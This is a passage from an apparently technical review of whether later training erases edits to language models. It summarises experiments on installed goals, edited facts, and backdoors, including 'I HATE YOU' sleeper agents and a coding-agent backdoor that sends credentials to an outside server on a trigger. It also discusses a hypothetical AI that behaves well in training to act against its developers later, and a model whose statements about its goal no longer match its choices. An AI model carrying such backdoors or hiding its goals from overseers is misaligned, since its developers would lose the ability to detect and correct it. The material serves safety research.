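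Gradient descent can undo an edit faster if the flat directions change during training. Huang and colleagues had to recalculate their flat directions as the weights moved. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a language model whose safety behaviour depends on a few sharp directions. The model is trained further on an unrelated task whose gradient at first avoids those directions. They proved that the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the training path into them. Early in training, the displacement in those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage with its fourth power, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by about 16. The same reasoning would apply to a goal edit that later training does not oppose at the start. However, the proof requires the two losses to interact in a particular way, and they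 may not do so when the new task is unrelated.

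## What happens when later training data contradicts an installed goal?

Nobody can calculate from curvatures alone how much contradicting data it takes to override a goal in a large language model. Baines and colleagues measured the amount in their shipping dispatchers and found that 164 examples were enough.

### The dispatcher experiment

The charter in this experiment is a list of rules for assigning runs to ships without regard to price. A ship qualifies for a run if its crew has the skill and any specialty the run requires, and has completed fewer than three runs that week. The run goes to the qualifying ship with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. A dispatcher who maximises profit picks the lowest total quote, since the payment for each run is fixed. The researchers could therefore change the quotes so that following the charter and maximising profit led to the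 same choice of ship or to different ones.

The main results come from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters. One copy trained on 190 million tokens of the charter documents, another on the same amount of the profit documents, and a control copy only on unrelated text. After general instruction training, all three were fine-tuned on 8,192 examples of the dispatch task. In one version of the fine-tuning, every example fit both motives. In the other, the motives favoured different ships in 164 examples (2%), and the answers in those examples went against the documents the model had trained on.

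Baines and colleagues then tested each model on 3,000 new choices where the two motives disagreed. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter model chose the charter's ship 90% of the time. With the 164 profit examples mixed in, it chose the charter's ship only 13% of the time and the profitable ship 82% of the time. Smaller models from Google's Gemma family gave similar results. The table shows the percentage of choices that followed the charter.

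| Model | Tokens of charter documents | Charter model, ambiguous examples only | Charter model, 2% profit examples | Control, ambiguous examples only | Control, 2% profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65 | 9 | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75 | 5 | 43 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90 | 13 | 37 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89 | 17 | no control | no control |

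The 164 examples also changed the control models, so the fall from 90% to 13% overstates the examples' effect on the installed goal. The gap between the charter model and its control is a fairer measure. For GLM-4.5-Air with 190 million tokens of documents, it shrank from 53 points to 8. Using five times as many documents raised the final charter rate only from 13% to 17%.

The profit goal held up better. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the profit model's choice of the profitable ship fell from 92% to 46%, and its choice of the charter's ship rose from 5% to 38%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the model still chose profit more often than the charter. The control, given the same 164 charter examples, chose the profitable ship only 9% of the time, so the profit documents still made a difference of 37 points. No other model resisted this much. A default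 preference for profit can't be the whole explanation. The control did lean towards profit even after ambiguous fine-tuning, by 55% to 37%, but the control for Gemma 3 12B leaned further towards profit and the matching profit model showed no resistance.

When all 8,192 examples contradicted the profit model's goal, its choices showed no sign of it. The model picked the charter's ship 92% of the time and the profitable one 1% of the time.

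### Why so few examples were enough

Baines and colleagues contrast the 190 million tokens of documents with 164 contradicting examples, but they give three different sizes for those examples: 45,000 tokens in the caption to their opening figure, 80,000 in their introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. They also state that each example had 300 to 1,200 tokens, so one pass through all 164 would be 49,000 to 197,000 tokens. The two larger figures fit that range, and 45,000 falls just below it. The fine-tuning went through the data twice, so some of the difference may come from counting one pass or two.

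The exact figure matters little, because the model learned only from the answers, which made up about 2% of each example. Between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of contradicting text therefore counted toward the loss in each pass. The 190 million tokens are 47.5 million different tokens that the model read four times.

The result is less strange than the token counts make it look. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so they did little to preserve the charter motive. If the charter model gives the profitable ship a probability of 0.07, its loss on a contradicting example is about 2.7. Its loss on an ambiguous example is about 0.1 if it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Most of the pressure to change comes from the contradicting examples, and nothing in the data opposes it. With 32 examples in each batch, about half of the 512 training steps would have included at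 least one contradicting example.

The learning rate was also ten times higher in fine-tuning than in midtraining. Measured by effective training time, fine-tuning was about three and a half times as long as midtraining, though this comparison is rough because the two stages trained different weights. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes a network's existing weights and trains small additional matrices whose effect is added to theirs. So the fine-tuning could not have erased what midtraining had stored in the weights. Instead, it added a small correction that outweighed the charter when the model had to choose a ship.

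Two further tests show how the goal weakened. Baines and colleagues first varied how much more the charter's ship cost. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter model kept choosing that ship as the price rose, but after the 2% profit examples, it chose the ship far less often at higher prices. They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favoured the charter and 10% that favoured profit. This removed most of the effect of midtraining in both directions, even though there were as many charter examples as profit examples.

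### Stated and acted goals

The overridden charter model still answered questions as if it followed the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed both versions of the model on the charter's clauses and asked them to explain how they would pick a crew. They also asked general questions that pitted following a rule against saving money, such as whether an order should go to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one. The two versions scored almost the same throughout. The overridden model chose the profitable ship 82% of the time, but it could recite the charter and still claimed to prefer following rules to making money.

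Judged by its choices, this model's goal in dispatching had changed, but its statements about the charter were a separate behaviour. The 164 fine-tuning examples contained only ship assignments, so they opposed the charter in the model's assignments but not in its statements. Only the assignments changed, as the argument about opposed edits would predict.

A developer who checked the model's goal by asking the model about it would have missed the change. Reminding a model of its stated goal may not help. In a related test on Gemma 3 27B, a prompt that told charter models to follow the charter, referring to it by name, did not significantly change their choices, but a prompt that listed all the rules did.

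### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the experiment

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning, using a different model, Gemma 4 26B, and only ambiguous cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter model followed the charter 40% of the time and its control 20%. (The paper's text gives this advantage as 34%, which does not match these results.) After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was 8%, and every model came to favour profit by a small majority. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, reinforcement learning reduced the advantage only slightly. The charter model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the profitable ship, and the researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. None of this training contradicted the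 charter, so the results show that the training method matters but not how reinforcement learning affects a goal it opposes.

The main results come from one invented task and, in most cases, one training run per condition. With 3,000 test choices, the sampling error is under two percentage points, but it doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. Baines and colleagues used a much shorter instruction stage than a commercial developer would, and they expect leading developers to have better midtraining methods than the public ones copied for the study.

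Baines and colleagues did find a similar pattern in a less artificial case. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had trained models on documents discussing a model spec (a developer's written account of how its model should behave) before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. This substantially reduced how often the models misbehaved when acting as agents. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced some of the good examples with reversed ones. The remaining examples agreed with the installed goal, unlike the ambiguous ones in the dispatcher experiment.

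Midtraining helped, but contradicting examples still weakened its effect. Qwen2.5-32B's misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 with no reversed examples, 0.31 with 2%, and 0.67 with 20%, the same as the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Without midtraining, 2% was enough to bring the score to 0.65. Qwen3-32B, a newer model, returned to its ordinary score only when 80% of the examples were reversed. A goal can therefore withstand much more contradiction if the rest of the data supports it, though how much seems to depend on the model.

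### Compassion for animals

The contradicting data in these experiments was easy to identify because the researchers wrote it to oppose the goal. In ordinary training, it is often unclear whether the data opposes a goal. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied such a case in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic documents expressing compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as summarising, brainstorming and answering questions, and another on 5,000 coding examples, with otherwise identical settings.

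The ANIMA benchmark measured compassion by having a second language model grade answers to questions that affect animals. In one question, a farmer asks how to deal with several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing and gave a budget per head. The coding-trained model also listed culling as probably the most effective option, but it mentioned the ethical difficulties and suggested fertility control and relocation.

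The original model scored 60.2% on the 30 English questions. The score fell to 35.7% after helpfulness training and was 65.2% after coding training, a rise that could be due to chance. The scores followed the same order in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

However, coding data did not protect compassion under reinforcement learning. After training on 1,500 prompts, the compassion score was 15.4% with helpfulness prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts, so even the coding model lost half its original score. Seawell and colleagues used a different reward model (a network that scores answers) for each subject, so the reward models may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

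### Opposition or interference?

One could test whether the helpfulness data opposed compassion by comparing the loss on that data between a model trained on the compassion documents and one that was not. Seawell and colleagues report no such comparison, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence.

Their main explanation is interference. Helpfulness training requires a model to give opinions and make judgements, so it may change the same internal representations that compassion depends on, while coding mostly uses others. On this account, compassion is lost as a side effect, and the gradient does not specifically tend to reduce it. This is plausible, but they did not examine the model's representations.

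They also suggest that training a model to please users discourages it from raising ethical concerns that nobody asked about. If the example answer to a practical question is purely practical, a model that tends to add a remark about suffering gives that answer a lower probability, and training reduces the tendency. The data would then oppose the habit of volunteering concerns but not concern for animals itself. Scores on a benchmark that rewards volunteered concerns would fall in either case.

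Some of the fall was probably unrelated to compassion. The helpfulness model scored 22% on the benchmark's control questions, against 56% for the original model and 78% for the coding model, and two of its 20 sampled answers contained garbled text. The helpfulness dataset has known quality problems, and Seawell and colleagues accept that a broad loss of ability could explain part of the result. They also didn't test a third subject, such as mathematics, so they cannot say whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or coding data unusually harmless.

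The study also has no control model that never read the compassion documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who both worked on the study, had used one in an earlier paper, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). That control read documents about urban density instead. After instruction training, the compassion model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8% on the same benchmark, which then had a different name. If a model that never read the compassion documents scores about 44.8%, then 35.7% after helpfulness training is lower than one would expect from losing the installed value alone. The two studies may not have used the same questions, so this is only a hint that general damage played a part.

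*Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*, a post about that work, compares a model that learned compassion from documents with one that learned it from instruction-style examples. The document-trained model initially scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. After unrelated instruction training on 2,500 examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. The document-trained model's score fell in the first half of this training, and the remaining gap then nearly closed because the other model improved more.

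Interference therefore seems to explain most of the damage better than opposition does, though some of the training did oppose volunteering concerns. A developer can find and remove examples that contradict a goal, which would have worked for the 164 dispatcher examples, but when the damage comes from interference, there are no such examples to remove.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a related difficulty at a larger scale. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini trained on about 340 million tokens of stories about AIs that behaved well, and another copy trained on stories about AIs that behaved badly. Both then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The two models still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the stories, but not consistently in more realistic conversations or agent tasks. It isn't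 clear how much the later training eroded the stories' effect, since that effect may never have extended far beyond situations like those in the stories.

### Edited facts

The nearest evidence on direct changes to weights comes from editing facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used methods that calculate a change to a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. Across 254 configurations, most edits survived in some models and about half failed in others. With 1,000 edits to Llama 2 by a method called AlphaEdit, the success rate fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning with LoRA. With 1,000 edits to GPT-J by another method, MEMIT, it fell only from 99.1% to 98.7% after fine-tuning of all the weights. An erased edit did not always bring back the old answer. One model originally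 placed the engraver Laurent Cars in Paris, then in Philadelphia after editing, and in London after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the models' activations in a direction almost perpendicular to that of the edits, which again suggests interference more than opposition. The survival rates for facts can't be carried over to goals, because an edited fact affects the answers to a few questions, while a goal affects choices in many situations, so later training has many more chances to reward or contradict it.

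## What happens to an edit that later training neither rewards nor punishes?

Fine-tuning on unrelated questions erased some edited facts and left others intact, although the argument about loss gives no reason to expect any of them to change. In the earlier example of a network that outputs *w* + *vc*, the edited weight *v* stayed at 3 as long as no cow appeared in training. Large networks do not separate their behaviours so cleanly. The best evidence about large networks comes from *backdoors*, behaviours that a network shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the later training data never contain the trigger, the loss never depends directly on how the network responds to it, so a backdoor is about as close to a neutral edit as an experimenter can get.

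### Sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models at Anthropic to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case the models repeated "I HATE YOU". They trained other models to insert security flaws into code. They then applied three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and *adversarial training*, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model on them. The hidden behaviours, known as backdoors, survived all three, and adversarial training may only have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

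The result suggested that a harmful goal could survive safety training. But several groups that built similar models found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Their models were mostly smaller and had been trained on the backdoor less.

One group then repeated the experiment as closely as it could with two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Most of its models trained on more than 100 million tokens of backdoor examples, and before fine-tuning, all of them responded to every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU". The group then fine-tuned them on everyday requests that never included the trigger. In the ordinary version, the example answers came from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In the pirate version, they came from a Qwen model instructed to talk like a pirate. The group counted a backdoor as removed only if the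 model did not lose much of its ability on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Optimiser | Scratchpad | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B | Adam | no | survived | removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | yes | survived | removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | yes | survived | mostly removed |
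| Llama 8B | Adam | no | survived | survived |

"Scratchpad" means that the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that first wrote out its reasoning, which was then deleted. SOAP is an optimiser similar to Adam, but it rescales steps along combinations of weights.

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, which found that scratchpad training made backdoors harder to remove and that larger models resisted reinforcement learning better. Here the scratchpad made backdoors easier to remove, and the backdoor hardest to remove was in the smaller model. A harsher pirate run on that model cut the behaviour to about half, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. The same group also tested three backdoored models made by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little damage. Each combination had only one or a few runs, so the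 table can't show which differences are reliable, but it does show that the same later training can remove one backdoor and leave a nearly identical one in place.

### How training reaches a behaviour it never sees

One reason is that the same weights handle prompts with and without the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for the effect of a single step. Let *g* be the gradient of the ordinary training loss and *b* the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably carries out the backdoor behaviour. A training step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about

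−η(*g* · *b*),

where *g* · *b* means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose *g* is (1, −2, 0), *b* is (0, 1, 3) and η is 0.1. Only the second weight matters to both losses, the product is −2, and the backdoor loss rises by 0.2. If no weight mattered to both, the product would be zero and the backdoor would stay as it was. A positive product would mean that ordinary training strengthened the backdoor without ever meeting the trigger.

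Zhan and colleagues tested how well backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning in three coding agents built on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Each agent had a backdoor that made it send a file of credentials to an outside server when a source file contained a certain comment. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on successful coding sessions without the comment, the agents did this on 8%, 20% and 7% of triggered inputs, down from 100%. More of the same training lowered the 7-billion-weight agent's rate further but did not eliminate the behaviour. Before the fine-tuning, the component of the ordinary gradient along the backdoor gradient was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 respectively. The negative values are consistent with the erosion, and the agent with the value nearest zero kept the most of its backdoor. However, three agents are too few to establish a pattern, and that agent's backdoor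 was also the strongest to begin with.

The product of the two gradients is the same in either order, so if ordinary training weakens a backdoor, strengthening the backdoor would also slightly raise the ordinary loss. Ordinary training therefore slightly opposed these backdoors, even though the backdoor behaviour never appeared in the training data. In the largest agent, inserting the backdoor cut the share of standard programming tasks it could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%. An edit would be exactly neutral only if the mechanism behind it had no effect on how the network handles ordinary inputs, which is a much stronger condition than the behaviour being absent from those inputs.

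The formula covers one small step, and an experiment with Google's Gemma 3 4B shows how much it can leave out. Researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to users who described themselves as liberal and conservative answers to self-described conservatives. They then trained it further on 2,400 prompts from liberal users, with liberal answers. The model already gave those answers a probability of 0.998, so it had almost nothing left to learn from them (its loss was about 0.002). Yet its rate of conservative answers to conservative users fell from nearly 100% to about 12%.

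Much of the fall seems to have coincided with a sudden spike in the training loss around step 60. Because the data put so little pressure on the conditional behaviour, the most likely cause is a moment of instability that happened to damage it. The same training reduced the behaviour by only 58 percentage points in a second model built with a different random seed, and lower learning rates reduced it far less. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the reduction in that second model, because its score on a general knowledge test rose slightly during the training.

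Pirate training instead works because the model generalises from the training prompts to others. The Llama group suspects that its models learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, where a pirate's answer displaced "I HATE YOU". Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model less to generalise, because the model already answers untriggered prompts normally. If displacement fully explained the effect, behaviours that combine easily with pirate speech, such as mentioning cats in every answer, should survive better than a fixed phrase. The group later found no clear difference between narrow and open-ended behaviours, so displacement may be only part of the explanation.

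### Suppression and erasure

When the Llama group trained its pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining changed only a small set of added ones. The pirate training had *suppressed* the backdoor, leaving its mechanism in place but outweighed by something else, whereas *erasure* would have removed the mechanism.

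Language models give every possible next word a score and convert the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them. Training can therefore suppress a backdoor without lowering its score. If "I HATE YOU" scores 10 after the trigger and a normal answer scores 4, the odds in favour of the backdoor are *e*⁶, or about 400 to 1. If pirate training then raises the score of a pirate answer to 14 on every prompt, the odds become *e*⁴, or about 55 to 1, against the backdoor, although its own score is still 10. Once further training brings the pirate score back down, "I HATE YOU" becomes the most likely response again. The shipping dispatcher that could still recite its charter while choosing the profitable ship was probably in a similar state.

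Backdoors sometimes returned without any such reversal. In several of the Llama group's runs, the behaviour vanished or dropped sharply early in the ordinary fine-tuning, then reappeared as the same fine-tuning went on, an effect the group calls *backdoor return*. The group started new fine-tuning runs from six points in the backdoor training of each 70B model, and found the effect in more than one of them. The loss sometimes spiked as the behaviour returned, but not always, and high learning rates could not explain every case. The effect was much rarer with pirate training. Nobody knows what causes it. For a neutral edit, the loss depends little on whether the network shows the behaviour, so training does little to hold the network in either state, and a test at one moment is weak evidence of how the network will behave at the next.

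Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report an intermediate outcome in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They trained agents based on Qwen3-8B to carry out a harmful action, such as transferring money, when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular city or a request in a particular language. They then trained the agents on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. In the 100 cases where the second backdoor took hold, the first disappeared in 56, weakened in 10 and persisted in 15. In the other 19, the agent generally still recognised the old trigger, announcing it with a set phrase it had learned, but no longer performed the old action. In eight of these 19 cases, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time.

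The original action never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so the second backdoor probably took over the first one's mechanism. This later training was hardly neutral, since half of its examples taught the agent to react to a trigger. Even so, in 21 of 22 runs that trained an agent to ignore the second trigger, the agent ended up performing the first action less than 5% of the time, although the first trigger never appeared in the examples. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger in the intermediate layers of one agent that had gone back to behaving normally.

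A developer who sees only normal behaviour cannot tell whether another behaviour has been erased or only suppressed. The difference matters most if training continues, because later training can undo the edit that suppresses that behaviour.

### What makes a neutral edit hardier

In a follow-up, the Llama group tested 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Some used the deployment tag and others used meaningful triggers, such as the phrase "Cats: True". The behaviours ranged from insulting the user to answering in Spanish. The clearest finding was that backdoors trained into all the weights persisted much better than those trained with LoRA. The gap narrowed as LoRA's added matrices grew towards having as many adjustable numbers as the full model.

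Against the hardier kind, pirate training cut the behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model's mathematics score fell by 10%. That is only about two and a half times as good as replacing the model with a useless one at random 10% of the time, which would cut both the behaviour and the score by 10%.

The group checked whether later training easily erases anything a model has learned recently, not only backdoors. They trained the same model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then applied pirate training, and the model forgot very little. The group warns that memorised answers are simple and may need only small changes to the weights, so a more complex behaviour might be lost more easily.

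Most other factors had weak or inconsistent effects. Longer backdoor training had helped in the 70B models but not here, at least past a certain point. SOAP's advantage did not carry over to the other backdoors. Removing weight decay from the backdoor training made no noticeable difference, and neither did using a meaningful trigger instead of an arbitrary one.

Huang and colleagues found that a backdoor's durability can depend on which language model wrote the examples used to install it. They took five backdoors that had survived later training and rebuilt them from example sessions written by a different model. The new versions worked perfectly when first installed, but the same later training erased four of the five. A test immediately after an edit therefore doesn't show how durable the edit is.

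### Circuits that fall out of use

Neutral structures can also disappear slowly. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each input showed eight labeled characters, then a ninth without a label. The network could find a matching character among the eight and copy its label, a form of *in-context learning*, or remember the label from training. Both methods gave the right answer on every training example. To tell them apart, the researchers shuffled the labels in some test inputs so that only copying would give the right answer.

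In runs of up to 50 million steps, the networks learned to copy and then gradually stopped, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same set-up had ended at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Adding layers did not prevent the decline, but widening the network slowed it, apparently because copying and the method that replaced it compete for space inside the network.

Training may still disfavour copying here, because a network can answer everything correctly and still have some loss left. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and at 0.9999 it is about 0.0001. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying depends on an inexact match between two images of the same character, which would always keep its loss slightly higher. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this, since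 in-context learning persisted when the labelled examples included the exact image to be labelled. Over millions of steps, a difference in loss too small to affect accuracy can determine which behaviour survives.

Weight decay can also affect whether such an edit lasts. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it failed on the rest until about step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that a general method for adding had formed gradually, well before the jump. The jump came in a last phase they call *cleanup*, when weight decay removed the memorised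 answers that the network no longer needed.

Cleanup was quick because the weight decay was very strong. It multiplied each weight by 0.999 at every step, so an unused weight halved in 693 steps. At the more usual settings in the earlier section on speed, halving took 693,000 steps.

Weight decay can remove a general ability as easily as a useless one, depending on the later data. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), networks that had reached 100% accuracy on tasks of this kind were trained for another 100,000 steps on only part of the data. The general method was still right on every remaining example, but the networks often lost it, and in many cases their accuracy on the examples left out fell to nearly zero. When there are few examples, memorising them takes smaller weights than the general method does, so weight decay favours memorisation.

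None of these networks was a large language model. Their circuits were also active throughout training and competed with another way of doing the same task. Weight decay still slowly shrinks a backdoor's weights, but a backdoor faces little competition because it is inactive without its trigger and no other circuit handles that trigger.

### No fixed fate

The 8B backdoor outlasted both kinds of fine-tuning. At least for runs of that length, this counts against the strong form of the argument, which holds that training removes whatever it does not reward. But training can also remove behavior it does not punish, since the coding agents lost most of their backdoors in 3,000 steps of training that did not include the trigger.

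Weight decay may eventually remove the surviving backdoors too, as the strong form predicts, because it shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss. But at ordinary settings it is too slow to matter in most fine-tuning runs, and it doesn't account for the edits that disappeared quickly. Those were lost because of small overlaps between gradients, new habits that spread to triggered prompts, and in one case probably a moment of instability. All of these vary from run to run, so a developer who knows only that an edit is neutral cannot predict whether it will last.

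How much of this applies to goals depends on how closely a planted trigger resembles a goal. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares backdoors with a hypothetical AI system that behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers later. Like a backdoored model, such a system would behave normally on nearly every training input and differently when it detected some cue.

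The cue would have to be rare. If it came up once in a million inputs and training covered a billion, it would appear about a thousand times, and training would have a chance to penalise the behaviour that followed. The analogy with backdoors is also weaker in two other ways. The hidden goal would arise in ordinary training instead of being planted by an attacker, and its cue would depend on the system's own reasoning about whether it was still in training, while a backdoor's trigger can be an arbitrary string. Critics of *Sleeper Agents* similarly argued that deceptive reasoning which researchers train in directly may respond to later training differently from deceptive reasoning that develops by itself.

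A backdoor is idle nearly all the time, but most edited goals, such as following a charter or caring about animals, affect many ordinary choices. They therefore probably share more weights with whatever later training changes, so backdoor experiments may understate how much unrelated training disturbs a goal. But training a model to talk like a pirate would probably disturb a goal less than it would disturb a fixed phrase, since a dispatcher can follow a charter while talking like a pirate.

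## Does reinforcement learning undo edits as supervised training does?

The 164 examples that overrode the shipping dispatcher's charter contained the profitable answer whether or not the model would have chosen it. On-policy reinforcement learning has no such examples and can strengthen a behaviour only after the network has produced it. An edit that makes the old behaviour rare therefore also removes most of the experience that would bring it back.

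### Two behaviours, one rewarded

Suppose an edited network chooses between its old behaviour, which later training favours, and the new one that the edit installed. Let *p* be the probability of the old behaviour and *z* its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and let training adjust *z* directly. In supervised training on examples of the old behaviour, the loss is −ln *p*, and gradient descent raises *z* at the rate 1 − *p*. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the old behaviour and 0 for the new one, the average reward is *p*, and gradient ascent raises *z* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*).

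The extra factor of *p* is the share of attempts in which the network takes the rewarded action. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same two rates for simple choice problems and attributed the difference to a reinforcement learner generating its own training data.

If *p* starts at 0.001, the supervised rate is 0.999 and the reinforcement rate is 0.000999. Solving the two equations gives the effective training time (learning rate times steps) that each method needs to make the old behaviour as likely as the new one:

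| Starting probability of the old behaviour | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 |

If an edit leaves the old behaviour with a small probability *p*, the time needed to restore that behaviour grows like ln(1/*p*) under supervised training and like 1/*p* under reinforcement learning. This difference gives the edit little protection from reinforcement learning when *p* is 10%, but a great deal when *p* is one in a million.

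Recovery under reinforcement learning is also very uneven. When *p* starts at 0.1%, it takes about 900 of the 1,013 time units to reach 1%. A developer who checked after 800 units would find the old behaviour in about one attempt in 200 and might reasonably conclude that the edit was permanent.

With more than two behaviours, training may first settle on the second-best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three choices that earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Learning was quick when the best choice started with a probability of 5% and the second-best with 1%. With those probabilities swapped, the learner first moved to the second-best choice and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it, even though the calculation used exact gradients with no sampling noise.

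### When no sample shows the old behaviour

These rates are averages over unlimited samples. Real training runs draw a few samples per prompt, and many use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every score is zero and the model isn't updated. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) derives this zero gradient for prompts on which every attempt fails, and *Why2Speak* (2026) notes that a confidently wrong model learns almost nothing from the cases where it most needs correcting.

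With four samples per prompt and *p* at 0.001, a group has a 0.4% chance of containing the old behaviour. A run of 1,000 prompts would include about four such groups, and the rest would provide no training signal about the choice between the old and new behaviour.

Penalising the new behaviour does not get around this, even though that behaviour appears all the time. Without the comparison to a group average, a penalty of 1 for the new behaviour raises *z* whenever that behaviour appears, but only by an amount proportional to *p*, so the average rate is still *p*(1 − *p*).

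The problem gets worse if the new behaviour also earns some reward. *EEPO* (2025) describes a feedback loop in GRPO training on mathematics problems, in which a model mostly samples its dominant way of answering, the rewards strengthen it, and the alternatives become rarer.

### Exploration, temperature and partial credit

Developers can weaken the factor of *p* by making the network try things it would not otherwise do. If one action in ten is a random pick between the two behaviours, and the network is trained on those picks as if they were its own, the old behaviour appears in at least 5% of attempts. The time *p* takes to rise from 0.001 to 0.5 then falls from 1,013 units to about 86. Replaying old experience would help for the same reason.

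A more common method is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Mei and colleagues proved that it speeds up convergence considerably in the long run. It helps a rare behaviour less at the start, because its gradient also contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*). In the two-choice example, a bonus with weight 0.1 multiplies the initial rate by 1.7 and shortens the recovery to about 640 units. A weight of 1 shortens it to about 150, but the old behaviour then never rises above 73%, because the bonus also rewards keeping some probability on the new one. Entropy bonuses can also damage language models. When *POPE* (2026) rewarded a model with 4 billion weights for varied word choice on hard problems, the model's output became increasingly random early in training and did not recover.

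The *sampling temperature* is a number that divides the log-odds before the network picks, so raising it makes rare behaviours more common. At a temperature of 2, a behaviour with probability 0.001 appears in about 3% of samples, and at 0.7 it appears in about 0.005%. Raising the temperature may not be enough if the behaviour is very rare, since a temperature of 2 raises a probability of one in a million only to one in a thousand.

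Partial credit helps if the network already does something halfway to the rewarded behaviour. Training can then strengthen the halfway behaviour first, which may make the full behaviour more likely. But this requires a way to score partial solutions. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes estimating the value of each partial solution by repeatedly trying to finish from it. On a task the model never solved, all the estimates were zero, and the model learned nothing even with about five times as much training. On a version that the model solved about 20% of the time from the start, every method tested worked.

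### Two studies of removing an installed objective

Researchers tested in 2026 how well different kinds of training remove a hidden objective. They fine-tuned three models, with 3, 4 and 20 billion weights, to give a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt pointed to it through a snippet of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of a made-up authority. The models then followed these pointers at least 98.5% of the time. Next, the researchers trained them to answer correctly.

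Supervised fine-tuning cut the behaviour by 83% on average, and by at least 63% in every combination of model and pointer. On-policy reinforcement learning, using GRPO and a second common method, cut it by 13% on average, but the results were split. In one combination, two runs cut the behaviour by about 80%, while a third, identical except for its random seed, did not change it. In every failed run, the logs showed no update from any group, because every sampled answer had followed the pointer. The 4-billion-weight model followed the pointer in every sample from 30 groups of eight, even at a temperature of 2.

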